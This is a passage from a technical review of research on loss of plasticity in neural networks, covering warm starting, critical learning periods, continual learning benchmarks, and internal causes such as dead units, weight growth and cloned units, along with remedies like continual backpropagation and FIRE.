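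If this account holds for transformers in general, training on more tasks than the threshold may only delay memorising beyond the longest training run anyone has tried. Raventós and colleagues tested a version of this objection by training small models four times as long, and the threshold did not move. They also found that below the threshold, the best stopping time grew steadily with the number of tasks, but this pattern broke down near the threshold. Their test is limited, however, because Turnbull and Simon's theoretical curves extend to a trillion samples, though their kernel regression experiments stop at 50,000.

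*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, which Turnbull and Simon describe as treating the model's behaviour as a blend of the memorising and the general solution. Under both explanations, the model's gradual approach to the best solution for the training tasks is enough to cause fading, without a separate mechanism that damages in-context learning.

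### Stable at one level and changing at another

The tasks in the regression experiment changed with every sequence, but the distribution they were drawn from stayed fixed. Meta-learning, or training a system to learn new tasks, depends on this arrangement. Chan and colleagues contrast it with ordinary supervised training, where an image keeps the same label throughout. In meta-training the labels are new in each episode, so memorising them is useless and the model has to learn from the examples in that episode.

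A stable distribution of this kind does not guarantee an adaptable system. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained agents on a two-armed bandit problem. One arm always gave a reward of 0, while the other's average reward was fixed within an episode but varied between episodes around a mean of −1. The agents had memory, so they could learn within an episode without changing their weights.

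The best strategy depends on how much the second arm's average reward varies between episodes and how long an episode lasts. If that average has a standard deviation of 0.5, the second arm is better in about 2 per cent of episodes. Even if a single pull revealed its average exactly, trying it would lose 1 on average and gain only about 0.4 over the rest of a 100-pull episode. In a 1,000-pull episode the gain would be about 4, so trying it would be worthwhile. With a standard deviation of 2, it would be worthwhile in a 100-pull episode too. Random variation in the rewards slows learning and can remove the advantage of trying the second arm.

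The trained agents mostly matched the calculated optimum, with a sharp boundary between those that explored and those that always chose the safe arm. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks, differing only in their random starting weights, near the boundary on the side where learning was the better strategy. The networks split into two groups, one of which never tried the uncertain arm, so training can produce a rigid agent even when an adaptable one would earn more.

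Evolution can also serve as the outer training loop, as *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017) describes in its review of networks with evolved learning rules. With either evolution or gradient descent, "stable" has to refer to a particular level, because the label of one character can change while the rate at which labels change stays constant.

In the Omniglot experiment, for any α below 1, the labels keep flipping at a fixed rate and remain equally common, so the process as a whole is stationary. Ku and colleagues varied how quickly tasks changed within stationary processes but did not compare stationary training with training whose overall statistics changed. Their result supports the claim that a model stores whatever stays the same for long enough, but it does not show that a stationary distribution makes models rigid. The runs with α = 0 show that some stationary distributions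 strongly favour in-context learning.

### From small transformers to language models

A language model's training text combines both levels. The meaning of most words and the capital of France stay the same across billions of documents, but the subject, names and style change with each document and can usually be inferred from its text. By analogy with Omniglot, a model should store the constant parts and read the rest from its context. Experiments on four-layer transformers with one artificial task can't determine how well a network with billions of weights does both, or whether it ever has to give up one for the other. They also can't show whether fading happens on natural text, or how long it would take.

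Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of language models whose developers publish copies saved during training, with prompts similar to conflict prompts. They showed the models film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, then asked for the label of another review. Throughout training on randomly shuffled text, models alternated between following the examples and following the usual meaning of the words. On one set of reviews, smaller models consistently followed the usual meaning, while larger ones often followed the examples.

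The switches could be abrupt. In a related test, the answers to the sums in the prompt were 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of continuing the series. The OLMo 3 model with 32 billion weights scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion training tokens, zero after 2.19 trillion, and nearly 82 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

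This seems different from the steady fading in small transformers. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow strategies compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. In a preliminary test, they continued training the 32-billion-parameter model on text chosen to favour one strategy or the other, and its behaviour on the sums settled in the intended direction. If they are right, even well-shuffled training data varies enough from one stretch to the next to change which strategy a model uses.

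Saved copies of an earlier family, OLMo 2, show no lasting loss of in-context learning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could pick the right label from a prompt when each label appeared only once. The 7-billion-weight model could do this by 630 billion tokens and still could at 3.9 trillion, though by a slightly smaller margin. The 1-billion-weight model never learned to do it. In a different test, *From Copying to Composition* (2026) found that the larger model ranked the correct answer first on 53 per cent of prompts at 3.9 trillion tokens and on 64 per cent after 5 billion more. The mixture of training data changed at that point, so either the new data or the longer training could explain the gain.

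## Experiments that train networks on one dataset after another

Ku and colleagues did not retrain their finished transformers. Most experiments that do retrain a network change its data many times, so they measure the effect of repeated change. Experiments that change the data only once come closer to testing the effect of stable data, because the network first trains for a long time on one kind of data.

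### From half a dataset to all of it

A company whose data grow every day could save time by warm starting, which means continuing from yesterday's weights instead of training a new network. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this with the two-stage design that Berariu and colleagues later used. Ash and Adams trained one network on a random half of the images until it converged, then on all of them. For comparison, they trained a second network on all the images from random weights.

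The table shows the percentage of unseen images each network classified correctly after training with the Adam optimiser. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Network and dataset | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
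| 18-layer residual network, SVHN | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network, SVHN | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The warm-started residual network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, so it had lost none of its trainability, but its accuracy on new images suffered. Logistic regression lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on every dataset. Its loss has no separate local minima in which training could get stuck, so the starting point should hardly matter. A deep network can fit the same data in many ways, and the first phase of training seems to lead it to one that works less well on new images.

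Ash and Adams saved a copy of the network every five passes through the first half of the data and continued training from each copy. A few passes were enough to lower the final accuracy. The accuracy gap between warm starting and ordinary training was also larger when the first portion of the data was smaller. Both findings suggest that the harm comes from starting on too few images, not from training for a long time on a stable distribution. If the first portion were nearly the whole dataset, warm starting would be almost the same as ordinary training, so the gap should disappear.

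The training recipe probably made the gap larger than it would be in practice. Ash and Adams used no data augmentation (random shifts, flips and similar alterations that make a dataset more varied), and in the main comparison they kept the learning rate at 0.001 throughout. With other learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, so the damage was reversible. But the final weights of those networks had little correlation with their starting weights, and the networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, so warm starting saved almost no time.

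They also found a faster repair, called shrink and perturb, which multiplies every weight by a factor below one and adds a little random noise before each new phase of training. In a test that added 1,000 images at a time, a factor of 0.6 gave the same accuracy as training from scratch, with much shorter training. In 2024, Shin, Oh and colleagues proposed DASH, another repair for stationary settings. Liu and Mou describe it as making a network selectively forget noise that it has memorised.

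Shrink and perturb also offers an indirect check on ordinary training. Ash and Adams trained a network on all of CIFAR-10, shrank and perturbed its weights, trained it again on the same images, and repeated the process. Its accuracy improved only modestly, which they attributed to a slight regularising effect (the procedure discourages overfitting). A large improvement would have suggested that stable training was doing serious damage that a partial reset could undo. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) examines this use of the method on a stationary dataset.

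The number of training phases matters even when the distribution stays the same. In the test with 1,000 images at a time, the gap between warm and fresh networks widened as more images arrived. Berariu and colleagues likewise found that final performance got worse as they divided the earlier training into more phases, according to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*.

When the second dataset differs from the first, training on the first can help or hurt. Ash and Adams trained a residual network on one image collection and then on varying amounts of another. The earlier training usually helped when there were few images from the second collection. Past a certain number of images, a network trained from scratch on the second collection often did better, and for some dissimilar pairs it did better at every size. A developer who fine-tunes on a small dataset may therefore never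 notice harm from earlier training that would show up on a large one.

### From blurred images to sharp ones

An untreated cataract in infancy can leave a person with poor vision even after surgery. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They shrank the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarged them again, which destroys the fine detail. They trained one network on the blurred images for a set number of passes, then on the sharp originals for another 160. They trained a control network only on sharp images.

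Networks that switched early did almost as well as the control. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error rose, in the worst cases to three times the control's. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 passes but began at different times. It did the most harm during the early phase of rapid learning, peaking around pass 30, and did little or no harm later. This fits the suggestion from the copepod experiment that most of the damage would occur while the loss is still falling quickly. But the late blur came after the network had learned from sharp images, so recovering from it did not require learning anything new.

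The learning rate alone could have produced the effect. It shrank by 3 per cent with every pass, so a network that first saw sharp images at pass 100 began learning from them at about 5 per cent of the original rate. When Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate, the critical period was longer but still present. They also found critical periods in a residual network, in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and when using the Adam optimiser. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) later reported them in networks whose units only add and multiply, so the effect does not depend on units becoming inactive.

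Training first on upside-down images, or on the right images with the labels systematically swapped, did no lasting harm. In both cases, the network quickly reached the control's accuracy after the switch, however long the first phase had been. Replacing the images with pure noise did some harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred images that photographs have no fine detail.

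The experiment with upside-down images is the best evidence in this section on whether stable training harms later learning. The network trained on one unchanging dataset, sometimes for a long time, then on another, and ended up no worse than a network that had never seen the first. However, the change was easy, because an upside-down photograph contains much the same edges and textures as an upright one, and swapped labels require new connections only near the output.

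It is still unclear why training first on upside-down images did no harm when training first on half of an ordinary dataset did. One difference is that the upside-down phase used the full training set, and Achille's team also varied the images with random shifts and mirroring, so their network had less opportunity to overfit. In both experiments, the harmful first phase lacked something the network later needed, either fine detail or enough examples. If this explains the harm, a stable phase with rich data would be much less of a problem than one with poor data.

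### Thousands of tasks in sequence

Continual learning researchers usually train a network on a long series of tasks and measure how well it learns each one. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues built such a series from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give about half a million possible pairs. The tasks do not get harder over time, so a network that does worse on later tasks has become worse at learning.

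The best-known figures come from the April 2024 preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The version in *Nature* that August gives up to 88 per cent for the early tasks and describes the later performance as near or below the linear network's. The main settings were as follows:

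- The network had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and three fully connected layers. It saw images 32 pixels across.
- Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The network went through the training images 250 times in batches of 100, which makes 3,000 updates per task and six million over 2,000 tasks.
- The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent with momentum, at a constant step size of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. The results are averages over 30 runs.
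- At the start of each task, the experimenters set the weights leading into the two output units to zero. For the linear network this is a complete reset, so its performance cannot decline.

The error rate roughly doubled, from 11 to 23 per cent. Warm starting raised the residual network's error on CIFAR-10 from 22.0 to 25.6 per cent. The two increases are not strictly comparable, because the first is measured against the network's own early performance and the second against a fresh network on the same data. Still, a long series of changes seems to raise error much more than one change does.

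With the smaller step sizes, accuracy rose over the early tasks before it fell, presumably because features from one task helped with the next. With the largest step size, accuracy was highest on the first two tasks and eventually dropped below the linear network's. Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not occur when there are few tasks. This may partly explain why the language models that switched once from German or Finnish to English had no trouble.

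A second experiment used a training recipe closer to normal practice, which delayed the decline in performance but did not prevent it. An 18-layer residual network started with five classes from CIFAR-100 and received five more at a time until it had all 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting played little part. The recipe included data augmentation, a penalty on large weights and a learning rate that returned to its starting value with each new group of classes. The network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes until it reached about 40 classes, then fell behind. By the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower, even though it had gone through 4,000 passes in total and the fresh network only 200.

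The most useful experiment for separating the effect of change from that of training length used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, Dohare and colleagues chose a new random order for the pixels and applied it to every image, so the network had to learn the digits afresh. They changed the order every 10,000, 100,000 or one million examples and trained the network on 48 million examples in each case, which made 4,800, 480 or 48 tasks. Performance declined across tasks at all three rates, so loss of plasticity doesn't require frequent change.

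These three runs can't show which rate of change was worst for the network, because accuracy on each task was averaged over all its examples, including the first ones after the change. The network has much more time to recover during a task with a million examples than during one with 10,000, which raises its average accuracy even if it learns at the same speed.

### Agents whose own behaviour changes the data

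An agent that learns from rewards can face changing data even in a fixed environment, because it visits different situations as its behaviour improves. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with a standard method called PPO. In one version of the task, the friction between the robot's feet and the floor changed every two million steps. The robot learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse.

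In the other version, friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. The robot improved for about three million steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, as in the image experiments. Performance can therefore collapse even when the environment doesn't change.

The data the network received kept changing, because they depended on the robot's own changing movements. The result therefore does not prove that stable training destroys adaptability. Dohare and colleagues also measured how well the robot walked at the original friction, not how well it could learn a new one, and losing the ability to do a familiar task is a broader problem than being unable to adapt.

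In *Loss of plasticity in continual deep reinforcement learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that agents cycling through a sequence of Atari games lost their ability to learn good strategies. As with the ImageNet tasks, repeated practice at switching did not make the agents better at it.

Bordne and Biedenkapp tested whether random variation in an otherwise stable environment keeps a network plastic. They trained agents for a million steps on three simulated movement tasks, adding random noise to the agents' observations or actions. The task and the strength of the noise stayed the same throughout each run. They then applied their plasticity probe to the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward.

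The effect of the noise depended on how hard the task was. When the task was to make a four-legged body run, stronger noise made severe loss of plasticity more common, and most of the agents that did no better than random behaviour had suffered it. On the easiest task, making a two-legged walker run, agents trained with noisy observations stayed more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise kept these agents from settling too early on simple behaviour. However, the more plastic walkers did slightly worse at the task.

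Plasticity fell most early in training. Resetting the weights every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and it helped more when observations were noisier. In the hardest setting, however, the agent's estimates of future reward grew out of control, which Bordne and Biedenkapp consider a more serious problem than gradual loss of plasticity. Failure to learn a hard task is therefore not necessarily evidence of lost plasticity.

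### Gradual change

In most of the experiments with many tasks, each task replaced the last in a single step. Liu and Mou asked how much of the damage comes from this abruptness. In one test, a small network had to memorise random labels for MNIST images, and each new task assigned new random labels. With abrupt changes, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100 per cent to the level of guessing after about 50 tasks.

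To make the change gradual, they blended the labels. Suppose an image has the label 7 in the old task and 2 in the new one. A coefficient α rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps. In the first half of the transition the target moves from a certain 7 towards an even spread over all ten digits, and in the second half it moves from the even spread towards a certain 2:

- for α up to ½, target = (1 − 2α) × old label + 2α × even spread
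- for α from ½ to 1, target = (2α − 1) × new label + (2 − 2α) × even spread

At α = 0.25, for example, the network should give the digit 7 a probability of 0.55 and each of the other digits 0.05. With 50 steps per transition, the network kept nearly perfect accuracy for most of the series, with a minor loss after task 35. With only two steps per transition, accuracy fell less than with an abrupt change, but still substantially.

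The protection seems to come at least partly from making the change gradual, though the blended labels might also contribute. Halfway through each transition, the network has to give every digit the same probability, so it unlearns its confident old answers before it learns new ones. This might protect it however gradual the change is. But the two-step version also passes through the halfway point, and it protected the network much less than 50 steps did. Liu and Mou also trained a small transformer on a series of ciphers, replacing old examples with new ones a few at a time without blending any labels. Smaller steps again preserved more plasticity.

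Liu and Mou explain it with a theorem about a simplified case. If each small change moves the best weights only slightly, gradient descent can follow them, but a large change can leave the network's weights near a poor solution to the new task. The theorem assumes that each new loss function is a slightly stretched or rotated copy of the old one. Real tasks need not be related this way, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

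How much plasticity a network loses also depends on the task. When Liu and Mou scrambled the pixels of handwritten characters instead of changing the labels, the same kind of network lost only about 10 percentage points of test accuracy over 100 abrupt changes. They suggest that the network could reuse some of the features it had already learned. With random labels there is nothing to reuse, so benchmarks that use them probably overstate how much plasticity a network would lose under realistic changes.

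Networks can still get worse at learning when the data changes slowly. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a regression problem in which a few of the binary inputs stayed fixed, except that one of them flipped at regular, widely spaced intervals. The rule connecting inputs to outputs never changed. Over three million examples, the error first fell and then rose again for all six types of unit they tried. With two common types, it reached the error of a linear model.

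The size of the networks may explain the disagreement. The learner in the regression problem had five hidden units and the rule it was trying to learn had 100, so it had to keep readjusting as the inputs changed, much like Koop's agent on the ring. Liu and Mou's networks were large enough to fit each task almost perfectly. Abrupt change is a major cause of plasticity loss on their benchmarks, but a network with too little capacity can lose plasticity even when its data change slowly.

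### Exposure to change is not training for change

In the long series of thousands of abrupt tasks, networks got better at learning new tasks at first, then got worse, even though they constantly had new ones to learn. This counts against the simplest form of the neglect reading, in which a network's ability to learn declines only because training on stable data never requires it.

This is probably because each update lowers the loss only on the current task, even when another task is about to arrive. Unlike meta-learning or the experiment that selected bacteria for evolvability, training on an ordinary series of tasks does not reward readiness for the next one.

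These results fit the side-effect reading best, since the optimiser seems to erode plasticity while it solves each task. The remedies that work, such as penalties on large weights and the partial reinitialisation of little-used units, lend this reading some support because they change the weights in ways that the current task does not require. In Dohare's ImageNet experiment, such methods preserved plasticity without lowering accuracy over the whole series, so staying plastic did not appear to hurt performance much there.

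These experiments don't show that a network trained on stable data would have stayed more plastic. Showing that would require the fair test described in the first section, which none of them carries out in full. The experiment with upside-down images has a long stable phase, a new task and a control, but no network that trained on changing data first. The walking robot experiment includes both constant and changing friction, but no shared new task at the end.

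The scrambled-digit experiment comes closest to testing this question, because all its networks saw 48 million examples. To complete the design, one more network would train on 48 million examples with a single scrambling. All the networks, plus a newly initialized one, would then learn the same new scrambling.

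## What changes inside a network that stops learning well

A network on its two-thousandth task has the same design and training rule as on its first, so only the weights and any running averages the optimiser keeps differ. Dohare and colleagues therefore looked for useful properties of the random starting weights that are lost during training. As accuracy fell in their networks learning scrambled digits, more and more units stopped responding, the weights grew, and the outputs of different units became more alike. Other researchers have pointed to changes in the curvature of the loss.

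### Units that stop responding

Most networks in these experiments use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient for an incoming weight is proportional to the slope of this function, and the gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output. The slope and the output are both zero when the sum is negative, so a unit whose sum is negative for every example gets no gradient and its weights don't change.

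For example, a unit with weights of −1 and −2 and inputs between 0 and 1 can never have a positive weighted sum, so no new task with inputs in that range can revive it. A unit deeper in the network is more likely to recover, because changes in earlier layers may alter its inputs.

Dohare and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it output zero for all 2,000 sampled images at the start of a task. At one step size, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 scramblings of the digits. With Adam, the share rose early and levelled off at around 60 per cent.

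### Weights that grow

Many networks normalise the output of each layer, rescaling it to a standard average and spread. Doubling all the weights of such a layer doesn't change what the network computes, but it makes the layer learn more slowly.

Suppose the weight vector has a length of 1, the gradient has a length of 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step of gradient descent then has a length of 0.04, or 4 per cent of the weight vector's length. If the weight vector is twice as long, the optimiser has to move it twice as far to turn it through the same angle, so the loss changes half as fast with distance and the gradient has a length of only 0.2. The step is now 0.02 on a weight vector of length 2, or 1 per cent, which is a quarter of the original relative step. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its step stays the same and the relative step only halves.

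Lyle and colleagues call this quantity the effective learning rate in their 2025 work on grokking. It is η/‖θ‖² for gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for Adam, where η is the learning rate and θ is the weights. The formulas are exact only when the size of the weights doesn't affect the output, but other networks also tend to learn more slowly when their weights are larger.

The weights of a normalised layer grow under plain gradient descent whether or not the data change. Lengthening the weights does not alter the loss, so every gradient step is at right angles to them. By Pythagoras, a step of 0.04 from a length of 1 gives a length of √1.0016, or about 1.0008. Each later step also adds length, so the weights never shrink.

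Training can keep enlarging the weights in a classifier's last layer because larger weights can reduce the loss even when the network's answer is already right. If the correct class leads the only alternative by a score of 2, the cross-entropy loss is 0.13. Doubling the layer's weights raises the lead to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.02.

Grokking is a long delay between memorising the training data and generalising from them. Lyle and colleagues studied it in small transformers that learned addition modulo 117 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 117) from a fifth of all possible number pairs. Almost every network fitted its training pairs within about a thousand steps, but generalising to the other pairs can take far longer. During the delay, the network relies on features close to the random ones it started with. The team hypothesises that the network replaces these features by the same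 process that replaces outdated ones after the data change, and that this process stalls when the effective learning rate is too low.

Lyle and colleagues' remedy is to reset each layer's weights to their original length after every update, which holds the effective learning rate constant, and then to raise the learning rate from time to time. The increases can follow a schedule or respond to a detected shift in the loss, much as the averaging learner restarts after a jump. They report that this can trigger grokking at any point in training, and that it improves generalisation in warm-started image classifiers and in reinforcement learning. Each increase has to be temporary because the network also needs small steps to refine its outputs. Grokking happens on a fixed dataset, so a network can evidently get stuck with poor features even when its data doesn't change.

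### Features that become alike

The rank of a layer's outputs is the number of independent patterns among its units. Ordinary rank counts even the faintest pattern, so researchers use an effective rank that takes strength into account. Dohare and colleagues arrange the units' outputs on many examples in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern. If p_k is the share of the total that belongs to pattern k,

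effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97 per cent of the total strength and the other three have 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Low rank does not hurt performance on the current task if a few patterns are enough to solve it. Dohare and colleagues suggest that the damage builds up across tasks. Training produces a low-rank solution to the first task, and training on the second starts from that solution and ends at a still lower rank, so each new task begins with fewer patterns to build on.

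### Directions that lose their curvature

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction. Suppose a loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and the learning rate is 0.5. Each step halves the error in the first direction, but halving the error in the second takes almost 1,400 steps. Raising the learning rate helps only a little, because training becomes unstable in the first direction when the rate exceeds 2.

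In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that networks stop learning after most of their curvature has vanished. When a new task begins, too few directions have useful curvature for gradient descent to achieve much. For a simplified, linearised ReLU network, they derived how many such directions successful training requires. They also proved that the curvature corresponds to the independent ways small weight changes can alter the network's outputs. Dead and duplicated units leave fewer of these ways, so the loss of curvature may be the common result of the other changes rather than a separate cause.

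*FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that plasticity falls because the loss becomes too sharply curved for new data. This explanation and the previous one can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. In the two-direction example, if the curvature of the first direction rises from 1 to 10, the highest stable learning rate falls from 2 to 0.2, and progress in the flat direction becomes ten times slower.

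### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

Training on a new task fails to repair this damage, and Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) proved in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that in some cases it cannot. They looked for regions of weight space where the gradient always points along the region and never out of it, and identified two kinds. One contains units stuck where their slope is zero, such as the dead ReLUs above. The other contains cloned units, which compute the same thing.

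A network with one input x and two hidden ReLUs is enough to show how clones stay together. Unit i has incoming weight a_i and outgoing weight b_i, so the output is

y = b₁ReLU(a₁x) + b₂ReLU(a₂x)

Let both units have a = 1 and b = 0.5. The input is 2, the target is 4 and the loss is half the squared error.

- Each unit outputs 2, so y = 2 and the error is −2.
- The gradient for each outgoing weight is the error times the unit's output, or −4.
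- The gradient for each incoming weight is the error times the outgoing weight times the input, or −2.
- With a learning rate of 0.1, both units move to a = 1.2 and b = 0.9.

The units have changed but are still identical, and they will stay identical whatever the next example is. Suppose the task becomes y = |x|. Two ReLUs can represent this exactly if one has a = 1 and the other a = −1. But both clones have a positive incoming weight, so both output zero for negative inputs and receive no gradient from them. The network can learn the right-hand half of the function but will keep predicting zero for the left-hand half. A fresh network whose incoming weights start with opposite signs can learn both.

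Joudaki and colleagues proved the result for feed-forward networks of any depth and for groups of clones of any size. The clones' individual weights can differ as long as certain sums of them match. If every hidden unit belongs to a pair of clones, training can explore only about a quarter of the dimensions of weight space. The proof holds for any data, so this restriction remains when the task changes. It also remains under momentum and Adam if their running averages start out identical too.

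Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes, doubled their width by duplicating every unit, and trained them for another 500. Under both gradient descent and Adam, the copies stayed together. But in a fully connected network, adding random noise of about 1 per cent of the gradient's size to a single step was enough to start separating them. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also separated them. A small disturbance also moved a vision transformer out of the region where copies stay together, though not far. A network trained with plain gradient descent can therefore stay in such a region for ever, but a small disturbance is often enough to move it out.

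### Whether good training leads into these regions

Late in training on a fixed dataset, classifiers often undergo neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer gives almost the same output for every image of a class. The features then have low rank. Joudaki and colleagues regard this compression as good for generalisation, but they argue that it also pushes the network towards clones and frozen units. If so, the same process that makes training succeed on stable data would also damage plasticity, which is the strongest theoretical case for the side-effect reading.

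The mathematical support is a theorem about correlations between units. For two units with correlation c, the theorem's version of effective rank is 2/(1 + c²), which is 2 for unrelated units, 1.6 when c is 0.5, and 1 for clones, which are perfectly correlated. According to the theorem, passing a layer's weighted sums through a nonlinear function such as ReLU raises this rank by at least an amount that depends on the sum of c²(1 − c²) over all pairs of units. That amount is zero only if every correlation is 0, 1 or −1. Joudaki and colleagues conclude that once the rank stops rising, each pair of units must be either unrelated or perfectly correlated.

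This argument does not prove that compression produces clones. The theorem compares the inputs and outputs of a nonlinear function at a single moment, assuming normally distributed sums, and does not follow the weights through training. A layer can also have low rank without clones. If three units compute u, v and u + v, where u and v are unrelated, the layer has rank 2 but no unit is a copy of another. Even two units with identical outputs receive different gradients if their outgoing weights differ, so their outputs can become different during training.

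The argument for frozen units depends on the opposite pressure, towards diverse features. Joudaki and colleagues calculated that a ReLU separates correlated patterns better as its bias becomes more negative, which also makes it inactive on more inputs. They infer that a network that needs diverse features will push units towards inactivity. However, the calculation used random inputs and no training, and an ordinary loss function does not directly reward separation.

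To see whether clones and dead units emerge during training, the team trained four types of network on 40 tasks in a row, each with five classes from Tiny ImageNet and 500 updates. The shares of dead and duplicate units rose while training accuracy fell, by amounts that depended on the type of network. The team counted two units as duplicates if their outputs had a similarity above 0.95, so most of these units were probably close to the regions in the proof but not inside them. More importantly, the data kept changing, so the experiment did not test the claim directly. A direct test would be to train the same networks for 20,000 updates on one fixed set of classes, count the duplicates and then switch to a new task.

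Lyle and colleagues' work also poses a problem for Joudaki and colleagues' theory, which treats loss of plasticity as feature learning carried to an extreme. Lyle and colleagues instead blame too little feature learning after the data change. Both could be right if a network compresses its features early on and then stops revising them. But a higher learning rate can't separate units that are exact clones, because it scales both units' updates equally. Where raising the rate restored learning, exact clones were probably not the main obstacle.

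### Remedies as tests of the causes

If a remedy prevents one of these changes and the network keeps learning, that change becomes a more plausible cause of the learning problem. This test is rough because most remedies affect several things at once.

Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which targets unused units. It scores each unit by a running average of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It periodically gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb the network's output. New units are exempt from replacement for a set number of updates. In the growing CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

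Dohare and colleagues compared this method with several others on the scrambled digits, including L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and shrink and perturb, which combines that penalty with small random changes to the weights.

| Method | Weights | Dead units | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Keep growing | Increase | Falls | Substantial |
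| L2 regularisation | Stop growing | Increase | Lower than plain | Reduced |
| Shrink and perturb | Stop growing | Fewer, but still many | Lower than plain, higher than L2 | Almost none |
| Continual backpropagation | Stop growing | Almost none | Stays high | None |
| Dropout | Similar to plain | Similar to plain | Similar to plain | Worse than plain |
| Adam | Similar to plain | About 60 per cent | Large early drop | Severe |

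Low rank can't be the main cause of plasticity loss here, because L2 regularisation and shrink and perturb preserved more plasticity than plain training even though both led to lower rank. Weight growth fits better, since every method that stopped it helped. But dropout made the network learn worse while hardly affecting any of the three measures, so something they don't capture must also matter.

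The two teams disagree about normalisation, perhaps because a short experiment can miss a remedy's later failure. Joudaki and colleagues found that normalisation kept units active and diverse over their 40 tasks. Dohare and colleagues found the same at first, but later in their 800 tasks the normalised network had more dead units and lower accuracy than the plain one.

On the ImageNet pairs, L2 regularisation alone kept the network improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Continual backpropagation did even better. On the 5,000th task, the network trained with it reached its best accuracy in ten passes through the images, while a newly initialised network needed about 125, so the method was preserving useful features as well as plasticity.

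L2 regularisation was less successful with the walking robots. It prevented a decline only when it was strong enough to keep the weights very small, and the agent then learned only a mediocre way of walking. Regularisation a tenth as strong was enough when combined with continual backpropagation, and the constant-friction robot kept improving throughout its 50 million steps.

*Spectral Collapse* tested its explanation by combining L2 regularisation with a term that keeps the effective rank of the features high. The 2025 preprint of the paper reports that the combination matched or outperformed existing methods on a range of supervised and reinforcement-learning benchmarks. Because the method acts on both weight growth and rank, these results cannot show which matters more.

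FIRE changes the weights once, between one dataset and the next. It replaces each weight matrix W with the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, which is W(WᵀW)^(−1/2). If a matrix stretches one direction threefold and shrinks another to a tenth, FIRE sets both factors to 1 and keeps the directions. Han and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions such as uncorrelated inputs, that matrices close to this form limit the sharpest curvature, keep the rank high and make units about equally active.

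They tested FIRE on networks that trained on a tenth of an image dataset and then on all of it. FIRE beat every other remedy on two of three benchmarks, but DASH did better on the third, a small vision transformer. Methods that reset individual units, such as continual backpropagation, did poorly. Those methods protect trainability, but warm starting mainly harms generalisation. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that loss of trainability and loss of generalisation may have different causes.

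Han and colleagues also trained a language model of about 100 million weights on Wikipedia articles, then on a mixture of the articles and other web text. The longer the first phase continued past the model's best validation result, the worse the model did after the second phase. When they applied FIRE between the phases, the model did well even after the longest first phase. Starting again from random weights was worse than using no remedy. This is evidence that long training on one fixed dataset can leave a network harder to improve. However, overfitting may be responsible, since the model was already past its best validation result.

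### Whether a network needs random variation

Dohare and colleagues conclude that "sustained deep learning requires a random, non-gradient component". The proof about clones gives this some support. Gradient descent already picks examples at random, but a random example affects both clones in the same way, so separating them requires something that treats them differently.

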